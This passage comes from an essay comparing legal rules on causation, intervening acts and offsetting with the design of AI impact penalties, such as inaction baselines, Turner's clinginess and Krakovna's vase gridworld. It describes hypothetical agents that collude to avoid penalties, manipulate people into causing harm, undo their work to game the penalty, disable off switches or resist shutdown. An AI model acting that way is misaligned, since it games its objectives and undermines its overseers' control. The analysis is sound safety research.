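Steel doubts *Performance Cars*. He argues that someone who damages property owes the cost of repairing it even if the owner is no worse off overall, as when an earthquake would have destroyed a damaged car anyway. On that view, the second driver in *Performance Cars* would probably have to pay for the respray. Steel limits the argument to the damage itself. In his example, A carelessly breaks B's leg on the way to the airport, and B misses a flight on which both his legs would have been broken. Steel thinks B should recover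 the cost of treating the leg but not his lost earnings, because an injured leg is in a bad state whatever else would have happened, while earnings are lost only if B would otherwise have had them. Steel can therefore accept *Jobling*, which was about earnings.

### When somebody else chooses to do the harm

In the cases so far, the defendant did the damage directly and something else would have done it too. Sometimes the defendant only gives another person the opportunity to do damage. For example, a decorator carelessly leaves a house unlocked and a thief steals from it. The theft would not have happened without the decorator's carelessness, so the but-for test counts him as a cause. But the test would also count the thief's parents as a cause, because the thief would not exist without them.

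Lawyers call an act that ends the defendant's responsibility for what follows a *novus actus interveniens*, "a new intervening act". Hart and Honoré argued in *Causation in the Law* that a free, deliberate and informed human act usually has this effect. An act done under threat, or by someone who has been deceived or is too young to understand, usually does not. A defendant also cannot rely on another person's act if the defendant meant that person to do the harm.

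The decorator example comes from *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). He went out to buy wallpaper, left the front door unlocked, and had to pay for the jewellery a thief took while he was away. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but guarding against that was the decorator's duty. In *Lamb v Camden* (1981), a council broke a water main and the flooding made a house unfit to live in. Squatters moved in and wrecked it. The Court of Appeal refused damages for what the squatters did, although the three judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning thought it was the owner's job to keep squatters out, and that insurance should cover the loss.

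How easily each defendant could have foreseen what happened does not explain the two cases well. Thieves do not visit most houses left unlocked for an afternoon, while an empty house in London in the 1970s did attract squatters. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), where young offenders escaped from their guards and damaged a yacht, Lord Reid had proposed that the later act must have been very likely, a test the owner of the jewellery would find hard to meet.

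Section 34 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests a better explanation. If a natural force or an independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harm that comes from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Giving a child a loaded gun is careless because she may shoot someone. If she drops it on her foot and breaks a toe, the person who gave her the gun is not liable for the toe, because that harm comes from a different risk. Leaving a house unlocked is careless because thieves may get in. Breaking a water main is careless because of the damage the water may do, and the risk of squatters is at most a remote part of the reason.

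### Two robots and a fish pond

An impact penalty with an inaction baseline runs into the same problem as the hunters example. Imagine two cleaning robots, owned by different firms, that each have to empty a tank of used disinfectant near the same pond. A robot that tips its tank into the pond instead of driving to a drain saves time and so earns 10 more points of reward. One tank is enough to kill all 100 fish in the pond, and a second makes no further difference. Each robot loses 1 point for every fish that is dead but would be alive if that robot had done nothing.

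| What the robots do | Fish killed | Penalty for A | Penalty for B | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use the drain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A uses the pond | 100 | 100 | 0 | −90 | 0 |
| Only B uses the pond | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | −90 |
| Both use the pond | 100 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

When both robots use the pond, neither is penalized. If A did nothing, B's tank would still kill the fish, and vice versa. The stepwise inaction baseline gives the same result, because it also changes only one robot's action at a time. Raising the penalty per fish does not help, since it multiplies a difference of zero.

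A robot that uses the pond alone loses 90 points, so the penalty works as long as the other robot is sure to use the drain. If A is unsure what B will do, the pond gives A a higher expected score only if B is more than 90 per cent likely to use it too. But once both are using it, neither gains by stopping, and each scores more than if both had spared the fish. The robots do not have to communicate or plan this.

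A designer could remove both robots' actions from the baseline. If both used the pond, each would lose 100 points. But if only B used it, A would also lose 100 points for fish it never harmed, so A would have a reason to patrol the pond and block B. A court avoids this problem because, unlike an impact penalty, it first asks who did something wrong. It leaves out the other hunter's shot only when judging someone who fired.

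### Actual causation and a default

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) propose a definition of harm that supplies something like that first step. They want autonomous systems to have a formal definition because such systems lack people's informal understanding of harm. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp shortly before rebels would have attacked it and killed everyone there. The refugees would have died anyway, but it seems wrong to conclude that the drone did them no harm.

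Their definition uses a causal model, which is a list of variables with an equation for each one that shows how it depends on the others. For the pond, let A and B be 1 if that robot uses the pond and 0 if it uses the drain, and let D be 1 if the fish die. The symbol ∨ means "or", so the equation is

$$D = A \lor B$$

The definition then replaces the but-for test with a test of actual causation. The modeller still changes the act and checks whether the result changes, but may hold some other facts fixed at their actual values. The cause must also contain nothing unnecessary.

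This makes most difference when one cause gets in first. Suppose A empties its tank an hour before B. Let K with a subscript stand for the fish dying from that robot's disinfectant. B's tank can kill only fish that are still alive:

$$K_A = A, \qquad K_B = B \land \lnot K_A, \qquad D = K_A \lor K_B$$

Here ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The fish died from A's disinfectant, so K_B is 0. If the modeller holds K_B at 0 and changes A to 0, the fish live, so A's act is a cause of their deaths. B's act is not, because changing B makes no difference whatever else the modeller holds fixed. An inaction baseline would have penalized A for only one hour without fish. On this point, the definition gives the same result as the courts, which would make the first wrongdoer pay for the fish and would not make the second pay for fish that were already dead.

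If both robots empty their tanks at the same moment, changing A's act alone doesn't save the fish, because B's tank still kills them. Holding B's act at its real value doesn't help. Changing both acts saves the fish, and both changes are needed, so the two acts together are the cause. Beckers and colleagues call each act in such a group "part of a cause". In the example of the bus on the cliff, if thirteen people are enough to push it over, any eight of the twenty form a cause, because the bus stays put only if at least eight stop pushing.

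Causation is only half of their definition. They also give each outcome a utility between 0 and 1, which measures how good it is for the person concerned, and choose a default utility to compare it with. An event harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default
- the event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

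Suppose the pond's owner has a utility of 1 if the fish live and 0 if they die, with a default of 1. Both conditions hold for the pair of acts, so the robots together harmed the owner. This result is better than that of the inaction baseline, under which there is no harm, but we still need to decide how much each robot should lose. If each loses the full 100 points, the penalty exceeds the 10 points it saves by using the pond, whatever the other robot does. If they share the penalty equally, each loses 50, which is still more than it saves. But if eleven robots shared it, each would lose only about 9 points and save 10, so using the pond would be worthwhile again. Making every robot lose the full amount would be strange as compensation, because the owner would receive far more than the fish were worth. This isn't a problem for a penalty, because nobody receives the points.

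The default lets the definition separate harming people from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues compare a man who doesn't give a friend a set of golf clubs with a diner who doesn't tip a waiter. Both the friend and the waiter would have been better off otherwise. The friend had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the default is not having them and there is no harm. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default might include the tip, so not tipping might count as harm.

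This default is a level of wellbeing, whereas an inaction baseline is based on a default action. Richens, Beard and Thompson had earlier defined harm using a default action, and Beckers and colleagues object that under this definition an agent who takes the default action can never do harm. But a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction has harmed the patient, even if following the guidelines was the obvious default.

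Courts treat other wrongs differently from misfortunes, but the definition of causation does not. If a frost was going to kill the fish overnight, A's act in the evening is still a cause of their deaths. That resembles the rule for the car and the earthquake, but it is the opposite of *Jobling*. The designer can get closer to *Jobling* by lowering the default to 0 on nights when a hard frost is certain, because dead fish are then no worse than the default. To reproduce *Baker* as well, the designer would have to leave the default at 1 when another robot would have killed the fish, so the distinction between wrongs and misfortunes would come from the designer's choice of defaults rather than from the definition.

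Whether an act counts as a harm, and of what kind, also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car on a motorway within 8 seconds. Its rules give the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond to an alert, so the car instead swerves into a safety fence and injures him. Under the definition, the swerve is a harm but not a "strict" harm. Strict harm requires the alternative to be no worse than what happened, and doing nothing would have injured Bob more seriously. Bob replies that he would have steered round the obstacle if the car had alerted him. If he is right, the car has strictly harmed him once the model includes alerting him as an option.

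Beckers and colleagues claim to clarify what each side in such disputes is assuming, not to settle them. They also show that deciding whether harm occurred is computationally intractable in general, though they expect practical models to have few variables. An agent that had to run the test on every action in a busy building might need a larger model.

### Harm that runs through people's reactions

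Neither robot's effects depended on what a person did. Most agents outside a laboratory will affect people, who then make decisions, and a designer has to choose whether the penalty should count what those people do.

Alex Turner's forum post *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures* starts with an inaction baseline. People react to what the agent does, and their reactions add to its penalty, so the agent may try to prevent them. Turner calls an agent clingy if it tries to prevent other people's effects as well as its own. An inaction baseline therefore does not rule out interference like that in the sushi restaurant.

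He first tried a baseline in which the agent does nothing, but people behave as though they had seen it carry out its plan. Their reactions then appear in both worlds and cancel out. The baseline fails when the agent makes the reaction possible. Suppose it pushes a vase to where a person can break it, and the person does. In the baseline, the vase never moved, so the person can't break it, and the agent is penalized for the person's decision.

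Turner then compared the plan with the baseline one action at a time, and counted an effect only if it also occurred in the final outcome. If the agent pushes a vase off a table and catches it, nothing breaks and the agent receives no penalty. The match has to be exact, so an asteroid that will destroy everything later does not excuse the agent's damage. But two robots that kill the same fish at the same moment would still both avoid the penalty. Turner concluded that this version counted the agent's own effects and left out other people's.

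Not penalising the agent for other people's actions creates the opposite problem, because it can then get them to break the vases, perhaps by threats or persuasion. Researchers call this scapegoating. Turner thought the two failures lay at either end of a scale. If a designer holds the agent responsible for everything people do in response to it, the agent has a reason to restrict them. In legal terms, this designer never recognises a *novus actus*. A designer who treats people as fully responsible for themselves finds one in every human decision, and gives the agent a reason to use them.

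A commenter on the post doubted that counting people's reactions would make an agent stop them from acting, because preventing a whole population from acting is itself an enormous effect. The agent might instead learn to avoid influencing people unduly, which would be welcome. The commenter suggested combining the two baselines. Turner replied that he did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to undo the results of its own work. The commenter's argument is persuasive for drastic measures but less so for small ones, since an agent that withholds a piece of news may change the world less than one that lets people read it and respond.

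Actual causation does not remove the difficulty, because its definition has no rule under which a person's free choice interrupts the causal chain. A causal model treats a person's decision as a variable with an equation, just like the movement of a conveyor belt. If the agent had not pushed the vase, the person could not have broken it, so the push is a cause of the breakage.

### Could foreseeability draw the line?

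A designer might borrow the idea that people are responsible for reactions they should have foreseen. The table compares ways of counting reactions, using invented figures in which each theft, crash or broken window counts as 100 points. In the first row, an agent sends accurate traffic news to 1,000 drivers, and changing route raises each driver's chance of a crash by 0.01 percentage points. That adds 0.1 crashes on average, or 10 points.

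| What the agent does | Effect on what others do | Penalty if every reaction counts | If no reaction counts | If only reactions more likely than not count | Would a person probably be liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends accurate traffic news | 0.1 more crashes on average | 10 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Leaves a customer's door unlocked | Chance of theft rises from 1% to 11% | 10 | 0 | 0 | Yes, as in *Stansbie* |
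| Pays a teenager to break a window | Chance of breakage rises from 0% to 90% | 90 | 0 | 90 | Yes |

A threshold covers the bribe but not the traffic news, which improves on both of Turner's extremes. But it also leaves out the unlocked door. No threshold can reliably separate the door from the news, because the chance of at least one crash is about as high as the extra chance of a theft. Courts separate them by asking why the conduct was wrongful, which is the test in section 34. Leaving a door unlocked is wrong because it raises the risk of theft, whereas sending accurate traffic news is not wrong. A model could apply this test only if someone had listed which risks make which actions wrongful.

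Turner raised a similar problem when he asked how to distinguish, without value judgements, between an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase and one whose action merely precedes someone's decision to break it. Courts distinguish these cases by judging whether the choice was free, which is itself a value judgement. Turner suspected that there might be no concise solution without one.

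Part of the legal test may be easier to put into a model. A designer could simulate the agent's plan without the person's reaction to check whether the plan depends on it. Paying the teenager achieves nothing unless he breaks the window, so an agent that plans to pay him must be acting through him. The traffic news, by contrast, is useful whether or not anybody crashes. This check would catch many threats and bribes without a list of wrongful risks, but it would miss the unlocked door, because the agent gains nothing from the theft.

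The designer would also have to decide whose foresight counts. If it is the agent's own, as Naiff and Goel's proposal about predictable effects implies, an agent that predicts poorly is penalized for very little, while one that predicts very well is penalized for nearly everything that people do and becomes clingy again. Courts avoid this by asking what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen, regardless of the defendant's own abilities. The equivalent would be for the penalty to use a separate, fixed model to predict people's reactions. But if the agent predicts people better than that model does, it can act through reactions that the model fails to predict and avoid the penalty. The commenter on Turner's post similarly expected an agent to channel its impact through effects that are too hard to model.

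## Can a later benefit cancel an earlier harm?

An impact penalty may give an agent a reason to undo a change it has made. AI researchers call this offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld in which offsetting defeats the purpose of the task. A vase stands on a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points if it removes the vase from the belt. Each episode runs for 20 steps, so the agent has time to spare afterwards. The researchers wanted the agent to save the vase and then stay put.

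With the inaction baseline, the agent scores higher if it puts the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it departs from the baseline for as long as it stays whole. Suppose, with invented figures, that β is 2 and that the deviation measure is 1 for every step on which the vase is off the belt, or is whole when the baseline vase is broken. The baseline vase breaks at step 4. The agent takes the real vase off the belt at step 1. It can then either keep the vase off or put it back at step 3, in which case the vase breaks at step 6.

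With the stepwise inaction baseline and inaction rollouts, each action counts once, when the agent takes it. Saving the vase changes what will happen to it, so the agent receives a penalty of 2 points. Putting it back changes that again and adds another 2 points.

| Plan | Total with the inaction baseline | Total with the stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
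| Save the vase and keep it safe | 50 − 40 = 10 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Save the vase and put it back | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 4 = 46 |

Changing β does not solve the problem with the inaction baseline. With any positive β, saving the vase and then putting it back to break scores better than saving it for good, because it cuts the number of penalized steps from 20 to 4. If β rises above 2.5, saving the vase for good scores worse than doing nothing, but putting it back still scores better than doing nothing until β reaches 12.5.

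### Counting losses or counting all changes

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues report results for this gridworld on a scale where 1 means a saved vase and 0 a broken one. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Every penalty with the starting-state or stepwise inaction baseline did well. Scores with the inaction baseline depended on the deviation measure, and several were 0.

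Their measures other than unreachability share one form:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

Each x is something the agent might want later, such as reaching a particular state. Vₓ is how well the agent could achieve x from the baseline state s′ₜ or the actual state sₜ, and wₓ is a weight. The function f determines which differences count. A truncated difference, max(d, 0), counts only losses compared with the baseline, while an absolute difference, |d|, also counts gains.

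Suppose the vase has broken in the baseline but is actually safe on the floor. The agent can reach a state with a whole vase, which it could not do from the baseline, so the difference for that state is 0 − 1 = −1. Truncation changes this to 0, while taking the absolute value changes it to 1. Every penalty using absolute differences led the agent to put the vase back.

Truncation alone did not always prevent offsetting, because some versions of the penalty also discounted states that take longer to reach. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state five steps away counts as 0.99⁵, or about 0.95. In the baseline the vase is already broken, so if the agent would need five steps to get the real vase broken, this counts as a loss of about 0.05 in its ability to reach a broken vase. That ability is not worth protecting, but the agent loses no reward by moving in this gridworld, so even a small penalty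 gives it a reason to put the vase back. Discounted relative reachability scored 0 with or without truncation. Discounted attainable utility with truncation avoided offsetting some of the time, which the researchers attributed to the learning process not having settled.

Without discounting, relative reachability with truncation left the vase safe. Taking a vase off a belt is reversible, so the agent loses no points and has nothing to offset. But such a penalty ignores all reversible damage, so an agent could leave a kitchen in chaos without losing points if somebody could still tidy it. The truncated measures also did worse when the agent could disable its own off switch. Krakovna and colleagues note that absolute differences have a drawback too, since they make it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

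### The door

Not all offsetting is like this, so the stepwise inaction baseline is not an easy choice. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a case in which the agent ought to undo what it did. The agent starts in a house and opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, wind will knock over a vase inside. It can prevent this by closing the door behind it.

Suppose reaching the shop earns 10 points and closing the door loses 1 point because it takes time. Suppose also that β is 5 and that the vase adds a deviation of 1, counted once. For simplicity, nothing else counts as a deviation.

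| Plan | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline, only losses count | Stepwise baseline, all changes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the door open | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Close the door | 9 | 4 | −1 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 5 points when it opens the door, because the rollout shows the vase breaking. It does not get them back by closing the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. If the penalty also counts gains, the agent loses another 5 points for closing the door, because that saves the vase.

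Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt both bring the world closer to the one in which the agent did nothing. The inaction baseline therefore gives the agent a reason to do both, while the stepwise baseline gives it no reason to do either. Undiscounted relative reachability with truncation, combined with the inaction baseline, would probably lead the agent to close the door without putting the vase back, since the wind does irreversible damage and taking the vase off the belt does none. But that combination still ignores reversible effects, such as rain on the hall carpet.

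Stuart Armstrong has also objected that the stepwise baseline is inconsistent over time. An agent is inconsistent in this sense if it would give up reward now to restrict its own later choices. In the door example, if the agent could first fit a spring that closes the door automatically, the rollout would show the vase surviving and the trip would earn the full 10 points. The agent would give up nearly 5 points for the spring, although it would not give up 1 point to close the door itself.

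How the designer adds up the penalties determines whether the agent also changes its plan partway through. If the penalties accumulate step by step, the agent plans from the start to leave the door open and follows that plan. If the agent instead compares each whole plan with doing nothing from that point on, closing the door scores higher while the agent is still at home, by 9 points to 5. Once the agent is outside, the comparison starts again with the door already open, and walking away scores higher, by 10 points to 9. Armstrong's objection is strongest against this second agent, which abandons its original plan, although the first agent also leaves the door open.

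### Two proposed repairs

Krakovna and colleagues suggest keeping the inaction baseline and changing the task reward. The designer would reward the agent on every step that the vase is safe, rather than once for taking it off the belt. The agent would then stop receiving the reward if it put the vase back. They think it is reasonable to rely on the task reward here because a designer can describe what the task is meant to achieve without being able to list everything the agent should leave alone.

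The rewards have to be large enough. In the vase example, the agent loses 2 points a step by keeping the vase safe, so with a reward of 1 point a step it would do better by doing nothing. With a reward of 3 points a step, keeping the vase safe scores 60 − 40 = 20 points, while putting it back scores 6 − 8 = −2.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore other damage. At 5 points a step, for example, the agent would still gain by saving the vase even if it had to smash another one to reach it, losing 40 points over the episode. They also point out that many tasks have no completed state, because the agent earns its reward bit by bit. Finally, an agent that keeps earning after finishing its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off.

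The objection about switching off seems the most serious, since a penalty meant to make an agent safer would give it a new reason to resist control. Tasks whose benefits spread pose another problem. Suppose a medical agent earns its reward when a patient recovers from an infection that would otherwise have killed her. Everything she does afterward departs from the baseline. A designer can reward the agent for each day she stays healthy, but would struggle to reward it for every friendship and job that follows from her recovery. Lindner and colleagues note that designers cannot reward every consequence of a task, and the agent may offset any they leave out.

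Their own suggestion is to separate the results of a task from the means of doing it. The designer draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects, and marks the goal on it. The agent may not undo anything the goal leads to, but may undo other effects. In the vase example, the goal is to get the vase off the belt, and its survival follows from that, so the agent must leave it safe. In the shop example, the goal is to be at the shop. The open door comes before the goal, and the wind damage follows from the door, so the agent may close the door.

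This matches what people want in both cases, but someone has to supply the graph. Lindner and colleagues have not worked out how to apply the approach to tasks without a distinct goal. It may also protect harmful effects of the goal. If the goal is to warm a room to 25 degrees and the heat starts to wilt a plant, the wilting is a result of the goal, so an agent forbidden to interfere with such results could not move the plant into the shade. Lindner and colleagues conclude that offsetting remains unsolved and needs a new baseline.

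A designer could also restart the inaction baseline whenever the agent earns a reward. The rescued vase would then be part of the new baseline, so the agent would lose points for putting it back. The agent earns nothing for opening the front door, so the baseline would not restart at that point and the agent would still have a reason to close the door. But this works only if rewards mark finished tasks. If the agent also earned a point for leaving the house, the open door would become part of the new baseline.

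### Gains that reduce damages

When a claimant receives a benefit after a wrong, courts sometimes reduce the damages to account for it and sometimes ignore it. The make-whole principle, however, seems to require courts to count every benefit the claimant would not have had without the wrong.

Courts usually count what the claimant gains through mitigation, the steps the claimant takes, or should have taken, to reduce the loss. The leading case is *British Westinghouse v Underground Electric Railways* (1912). A London railway company bought steam turbines that used more coal than the contract allowed. After running them for some years, it replaced them with another maker's turbines, which were more efficient than the original ones would have been had they met the contract. It claimed the cost of the replacements. The House of Lords held that the savings from the new turbines had to be deducted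 from that claim.

Viscount Haldane, the Lord Chancellor, said that claimants cannot recover losses they could reasonably have avoided. If they respond to the breach by doing more than they had to, and this reduces their loss, it also reduces their damages. A claimant who takes sensible steps that fail can normally recover the cost of those steps.

A wrongdoer can also reduce damages by later putting the wrong right. The UK Supreme Court's *Stevens v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd (In Liquidation) and another* (2025) discusses *Target Holdings v Redferns* (1996), in which solicitors held £1.525 million for a lender. They were supposed to release the money only in exchange for a mortgage, but paid out almost all of it about a month before the mortgage was in place. The borrower later defaulted, and the property sold for £500,000 because its original valuation had been far too high.

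The Court of Appeal ordered the solicitors to restore the whole sum, less what the sale had raised. The House of Lords disagreed. For a month the lender could have lost everything, but the mortgage arrived, and it was at least arguable that the lender would have suffered the same loss if the solicitors had waited. Lord Browne-Wilkinson saw no reason for "stopping the clock" at the moment of the breach. The solicitors had created a temporary risk, as an agent does when it leaves the door open for a minute and closes it before the wind gets up.

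### Gains that courts ignore

In *Parry v Cleaver* (1969), a driver injured a policeman, who had to leave the force and began to draw a disability pension. The driver wanted the pension deducted from the policeman's lost wages. The House of Lords refused by three to two. Lord Reid compared the pension with insurance. He reasoned that a person who has paid premiums for years has bought the money, and it would be unjust for the benefit to go to whoever injured them. He thought the same of charity, because people who give money to an injured man mean to help him rather than the person who hurt him.

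This kind of gain is a collateral benefit, which reaches the claimant after the wrong but is too independent of it to reduce damages. The policeman would not have drawn the pension when he did without the accident, so a plain comparison with the but-for world would have deducted it from his damages. The court did deduct it for the years after he would have retired from the police. For those years he was claiming for a smaller retirement pension, so the judges offset one pension against the other.

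A payment from someone other than the wrongdoer can still cancel a loss. In *Swynson v Lowick Rose* (2017), accountants carelessly approved a deal, and Swynson lent £15 million to a company that could not pay it back. Swynson's owner, Mr Hunt, then lent the company his own money to repay Swynson. The UK Supreme Court held that the repayment had removed Swynson's loss. Mr Hunt could not recover the money from the accountants either, because they had owed their duty to Swynson, not to him.

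Lord Sumption reasoned that a benefit's character matters more than its source. Broadly, a benefit is collateral if it arises independently of the circumstances that caused the loss. Repayment of the loan that went wrong is not independent of those circumstances. This is logical, but the accountants escaped because Mr Hunt had moved money between himself and his own company. If he had simply given Swynson the same sum, the accountants would have had a much weaker case for a deduction.

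In *The New Flamenco*, the same court reached the opposite result a few weeks later. A charterer returned a cruise ship about two years early, in October 2007, and the owner sold it for $23.8 million. By November 2009, when the charter should have ended, the financial crisis had reduced the ship's value to $7 million. The owner was therefore about $16.8 million better off for having sold early. This was more than the profit it had lost on the charter, so the charterer argued that it owed nothing.

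The UK Supreme Court refused to count the gain. The owner could have sold the ship at any time, with or without the breach, and selling was a business decision the owner made at its own risk. The early return prompted the sale, but in the court's view it had not caused the gain in the relevant sense. If ship prices had risen after the sale, the owner could hardly have claimed the difference from the charterer.

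This is difficult to reconcile with a strict but-for test. If the charterer had kept the ship until 2009, the owner would probably have had a ship worth $7 million. *British Westinghouse* also involved a business decision, and the court took the gain into account. The difference seems to be that the railway bought new turbines to deal with the defects in the old ones, whereas selling a ship does not replace lost hire.

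### The same interest

Under section 920 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's earlier statement of the law, American courts count a benefit against damages only if it goes to the same interest that the wrong harmed, and only as far as is fair. If a trespasser digs up a field and improves its drainage, the better drainage reduces the damages for harm to the land. But if a man sells newspapers the story of his unlawful imprisonment, his fee does not reduce his damages for humiliation.

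Teng's concept of the currency of a loss helps explain this, because a court must identify the currency before it can make any comparison. If the currency is the prisoner's dignity, the newspaper's money is not part of the comparison.

The outcome then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the interest. When a doctor carelessly performs a sterilisation and the patient has a healthy child, some American courts let the parents claim the cost of raising the child. In *Sherlock v Stillwater Clinic* (1977), the Minnesota Supreme Court required a deduction for the comfort and companionship the child would bring. In *Marciniak v Lundborg* (1990), the Wisconsin Supreme Court refused to make that deduction, partly because the parents had gone to the doctor precisely to avoid those benefits. The child's company belongs in the comparison if the interest is family life as a whole, but not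 if it is the family's money.

Without some limit on which benefits count, wrongdoers could decide what other people should give up and what they should get in exchange. The prisoner, for example, was never asked whether he would trade his freedom for a fee, and he might have refused any amount. One could object that defining interests narrowly makes wrongdoers pay for more than the harm they do overall, which may discourage activities that are useful on balance.

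### Setting an earlier gain against a later loss

The agent that puts the vase back first provides a benefit and then takes it away, leaving things where they would have been. This is different from mitigation. In July 2025 the UK Supreme Court considered a similar pattern in *Stevens*. Mr Ruhan was a director of Hotel Portfolio II, which owned hotels near Hyde Park in London. In 2005 the company sold three of them for £125 million, their market value. The buyer appeared to belong to Mr Stevens, but Mr Stevens was acting for Mr Ruhan, who hid this from the company. Mr Ruhan later made more than £100 million by reselling the hotels, most of it through a dividend of about £95 million in March 2008.

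Because Mr Ruhan had made the profit by breaching his duty as a director, the law treated the dividend as the company's property from the moment he received it. He held it on a constructive trust, which arises automatically in such circumstances. About a week later he began spending it on his own projects in Qatar, and lost it all. When the company found out, it sued both men, accusing Mr Stevens of dishonestly helping Mr Ruhan spend the money. It recovered nothing from Mr Ruhan. The UK Supreme Court had to decide whether the spending had caused the company any loss.

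Everyone accepted that the company had received a fair price in 2005 and would never have developed the hotels itself. Mr Stevens argued that without the secret purchase there would have been no dividend, so the company had gained £95 million through one breach and lost it through another. The Court of Appeal agreed, but the UK Supreme Court reversed its decision by four to one.

| What the but-for world leaves out | What the company has there | Loss of the dividend |
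|---|---|---|
| The secret purchase and the spending | No dividend | None |
| The spending only | A dividend of £95 million | £95 million |

The two rows resemble the two baselines in the vase example. If the comparison leaves out everything since the start, the gain and the loss cancel, as they do for an agent with the inaction baseline. If it leaves out only the latest breach, as the majority chose to do, the spending counts in full, just as putting the vase back does under the stepwise baseline.

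Lord Briggs, who wrote for the majority, compared the dividend with a car or a dog. If someone takes your dog, you have lost a dog, even if the same person gave it to you. Mr Stevens's barrister relied on *Target*, arguing that if a court should not ignore what happened after a breach, it should not ignore what happened before the second breach either. Lord Briggs replied that *Target* was about a single breach and that the judges there had not had such a case in mind.

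Lord Briggs also compared Mr Stevens with an imaginary person whose only involvement was helping to spend the money. That person would have to pay for the loss. Lord Briggs thought it would make no sense for Mr Stevens to escape liability because he had also taken part in the earlier wrong.

Mr Stevens argued as a fallback that even if the spending was a loss, the earlier profit should be set against it. Trustees who commit several breaches generally cannot set a gain from one against a loss from another. They must make good the losses, and the beneficiary keeps the gains. According to the UK Supreme Court's official summary of *Stevens (Respondent) v Hotel Portfolio II UK Ltd (In Liquidation) and another* (2025), an exception exists only where the usual rule would be plainly inequitable. A connection between the gain and the loss is not enough. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that the answer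 may differ if a single breach produces both.

Lord Burrows dissented. He thought it artificial to divide the scheme into parts and would have compared the company's position with a world in which none of the scheme happened. He also worried that the company might recover the same money twice. His first point would be stronger if Mr Ruhan had planned the spending from the outset, but according to Lord Briggs, Mr Ruhan had not earmarked the profits for Qatar when he set out to acquire the hotels.

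An agent that has learned to save the vase and put it back plans both steps from the outset. On Lord Burrows's approach, the but-for world would leave out the whole plan, so the owner of the vase would have lost nothing. The majority's reasoning fits better with what the designer wants, because the dividend belonged to the company once it existed, however it came about. The owner of the vase likewise has a safe vase from the moment the agent takes it off the belt.

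### Putting someone back in danger

A rescuer could treat a person as the agent treats the vase. In most of the United States, a stranger who sees someone drowning in a river has no general duty to help. Suppose he pulls her out anyway, then puts her back in and she drowns. She is no worse off than if he had walked past.

Section 44 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* covers people who take charge of someone helpless without being required to. A rescuer who stops helping must take reasonable care not to leave the person worse off than before the rescue. That duty alone might not protect the swimmer, who is back where she started. But if the person seems to be in imminent danger of serious physical harm when the help ends, the rescuer must also take reasonable care about that danger before stopping. Leaving the swimmer in the river plainly fails this requirement.

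Section 39 covers cases like the door. People whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if they did nothing wrong in creating the risk. Opening a door on the way to the shop is not wrong, but leaving it to swing in the wind may be. American law can therefore require a person to close the door and forbid a person to let go of the swimmer, although both acts are forms of offsetting. It imposes a new duty when each choice arises, and neither duty depends on the total good and harm since the start.

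### Which legal tests could a model use?

The same-interest rule is the easiest to put into a formula. The deviation measures above apply f to each x separately before adding the results, so an improvement in one thing cannot cancel damage to another. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a measure without this feature, empowerment, which is how much control an agent has over its future. If an agent replaced the sushi on a belt with a vase, the vase would be destroyed but the sushi would survive. The agent might have as much control as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could miss the destruction of the vase. Comparing each item with itself would detect the loss, although somebody must still decide how finely to divide the items.

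But the same-interest rule does not distinguish the vase on the belt from the vase behind the door, because in each case the benefit and the harm concern the same vase.

A model with a separate variable for each person's actions could also record who provided a benefit, which would be useful when other people repair the harm an agent causes. If a neighbour buys the owner a new vase out of kindness, a court would not reduce the damages, and a designer may not want the agent to learn that it can break vases without penalty when neighbours replace them. The designer could leave the gift out of the actual state before comparing it with the baseline. Again, this does not help with the vase and the door, because in both cases the agent itself undoes the effect.

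The causal test is harder to copy. A causal model can show whether a gain depended on the wrong, but that was not enough in *The New Flamenco*, where the owner sold the ship because the charterer had returned it. The judges required a sufficiently close link, and a causal model does not define how close the link must be. By contrast, Lindner and colleagues use their graph only to test whether an effect follows from the goal. A program can check this once the designer has marked the goal, and the test distinguishes the vase from the door.

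Damages also compensate a claimant only for being worse off, whereas many impact penalties count changes for better or worse. A court would therefore not treat a rescued vase as something to put right. Truncated differences likewise limit a penalty to changes for the worse, which is why undiscounted relative reachability stopped the agent from putting the vase back. But they give the agent no reason to keep the vase safe, because the vase is broken in the baseline and the penalty is zero whether or not the real one survives.

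Section 44 suggests a way to supply that reason. Before the agent lets go of an object, a program could run an inaction rollout to check whether the object will soon be irreversibly damaged, and penalize the agent if so, regardless of what would have happened without the agent. This would protect the rescued vase, but it would also penalize an agent that lifted a dish of sushi to clean the belt and then put it back for the customer to eat. The rollout shows an irreversible change in both cases, so the designer would still have to specify that eating the sushi is acceptable and breaking the vase is not.

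## How can anyone know what would have happened?

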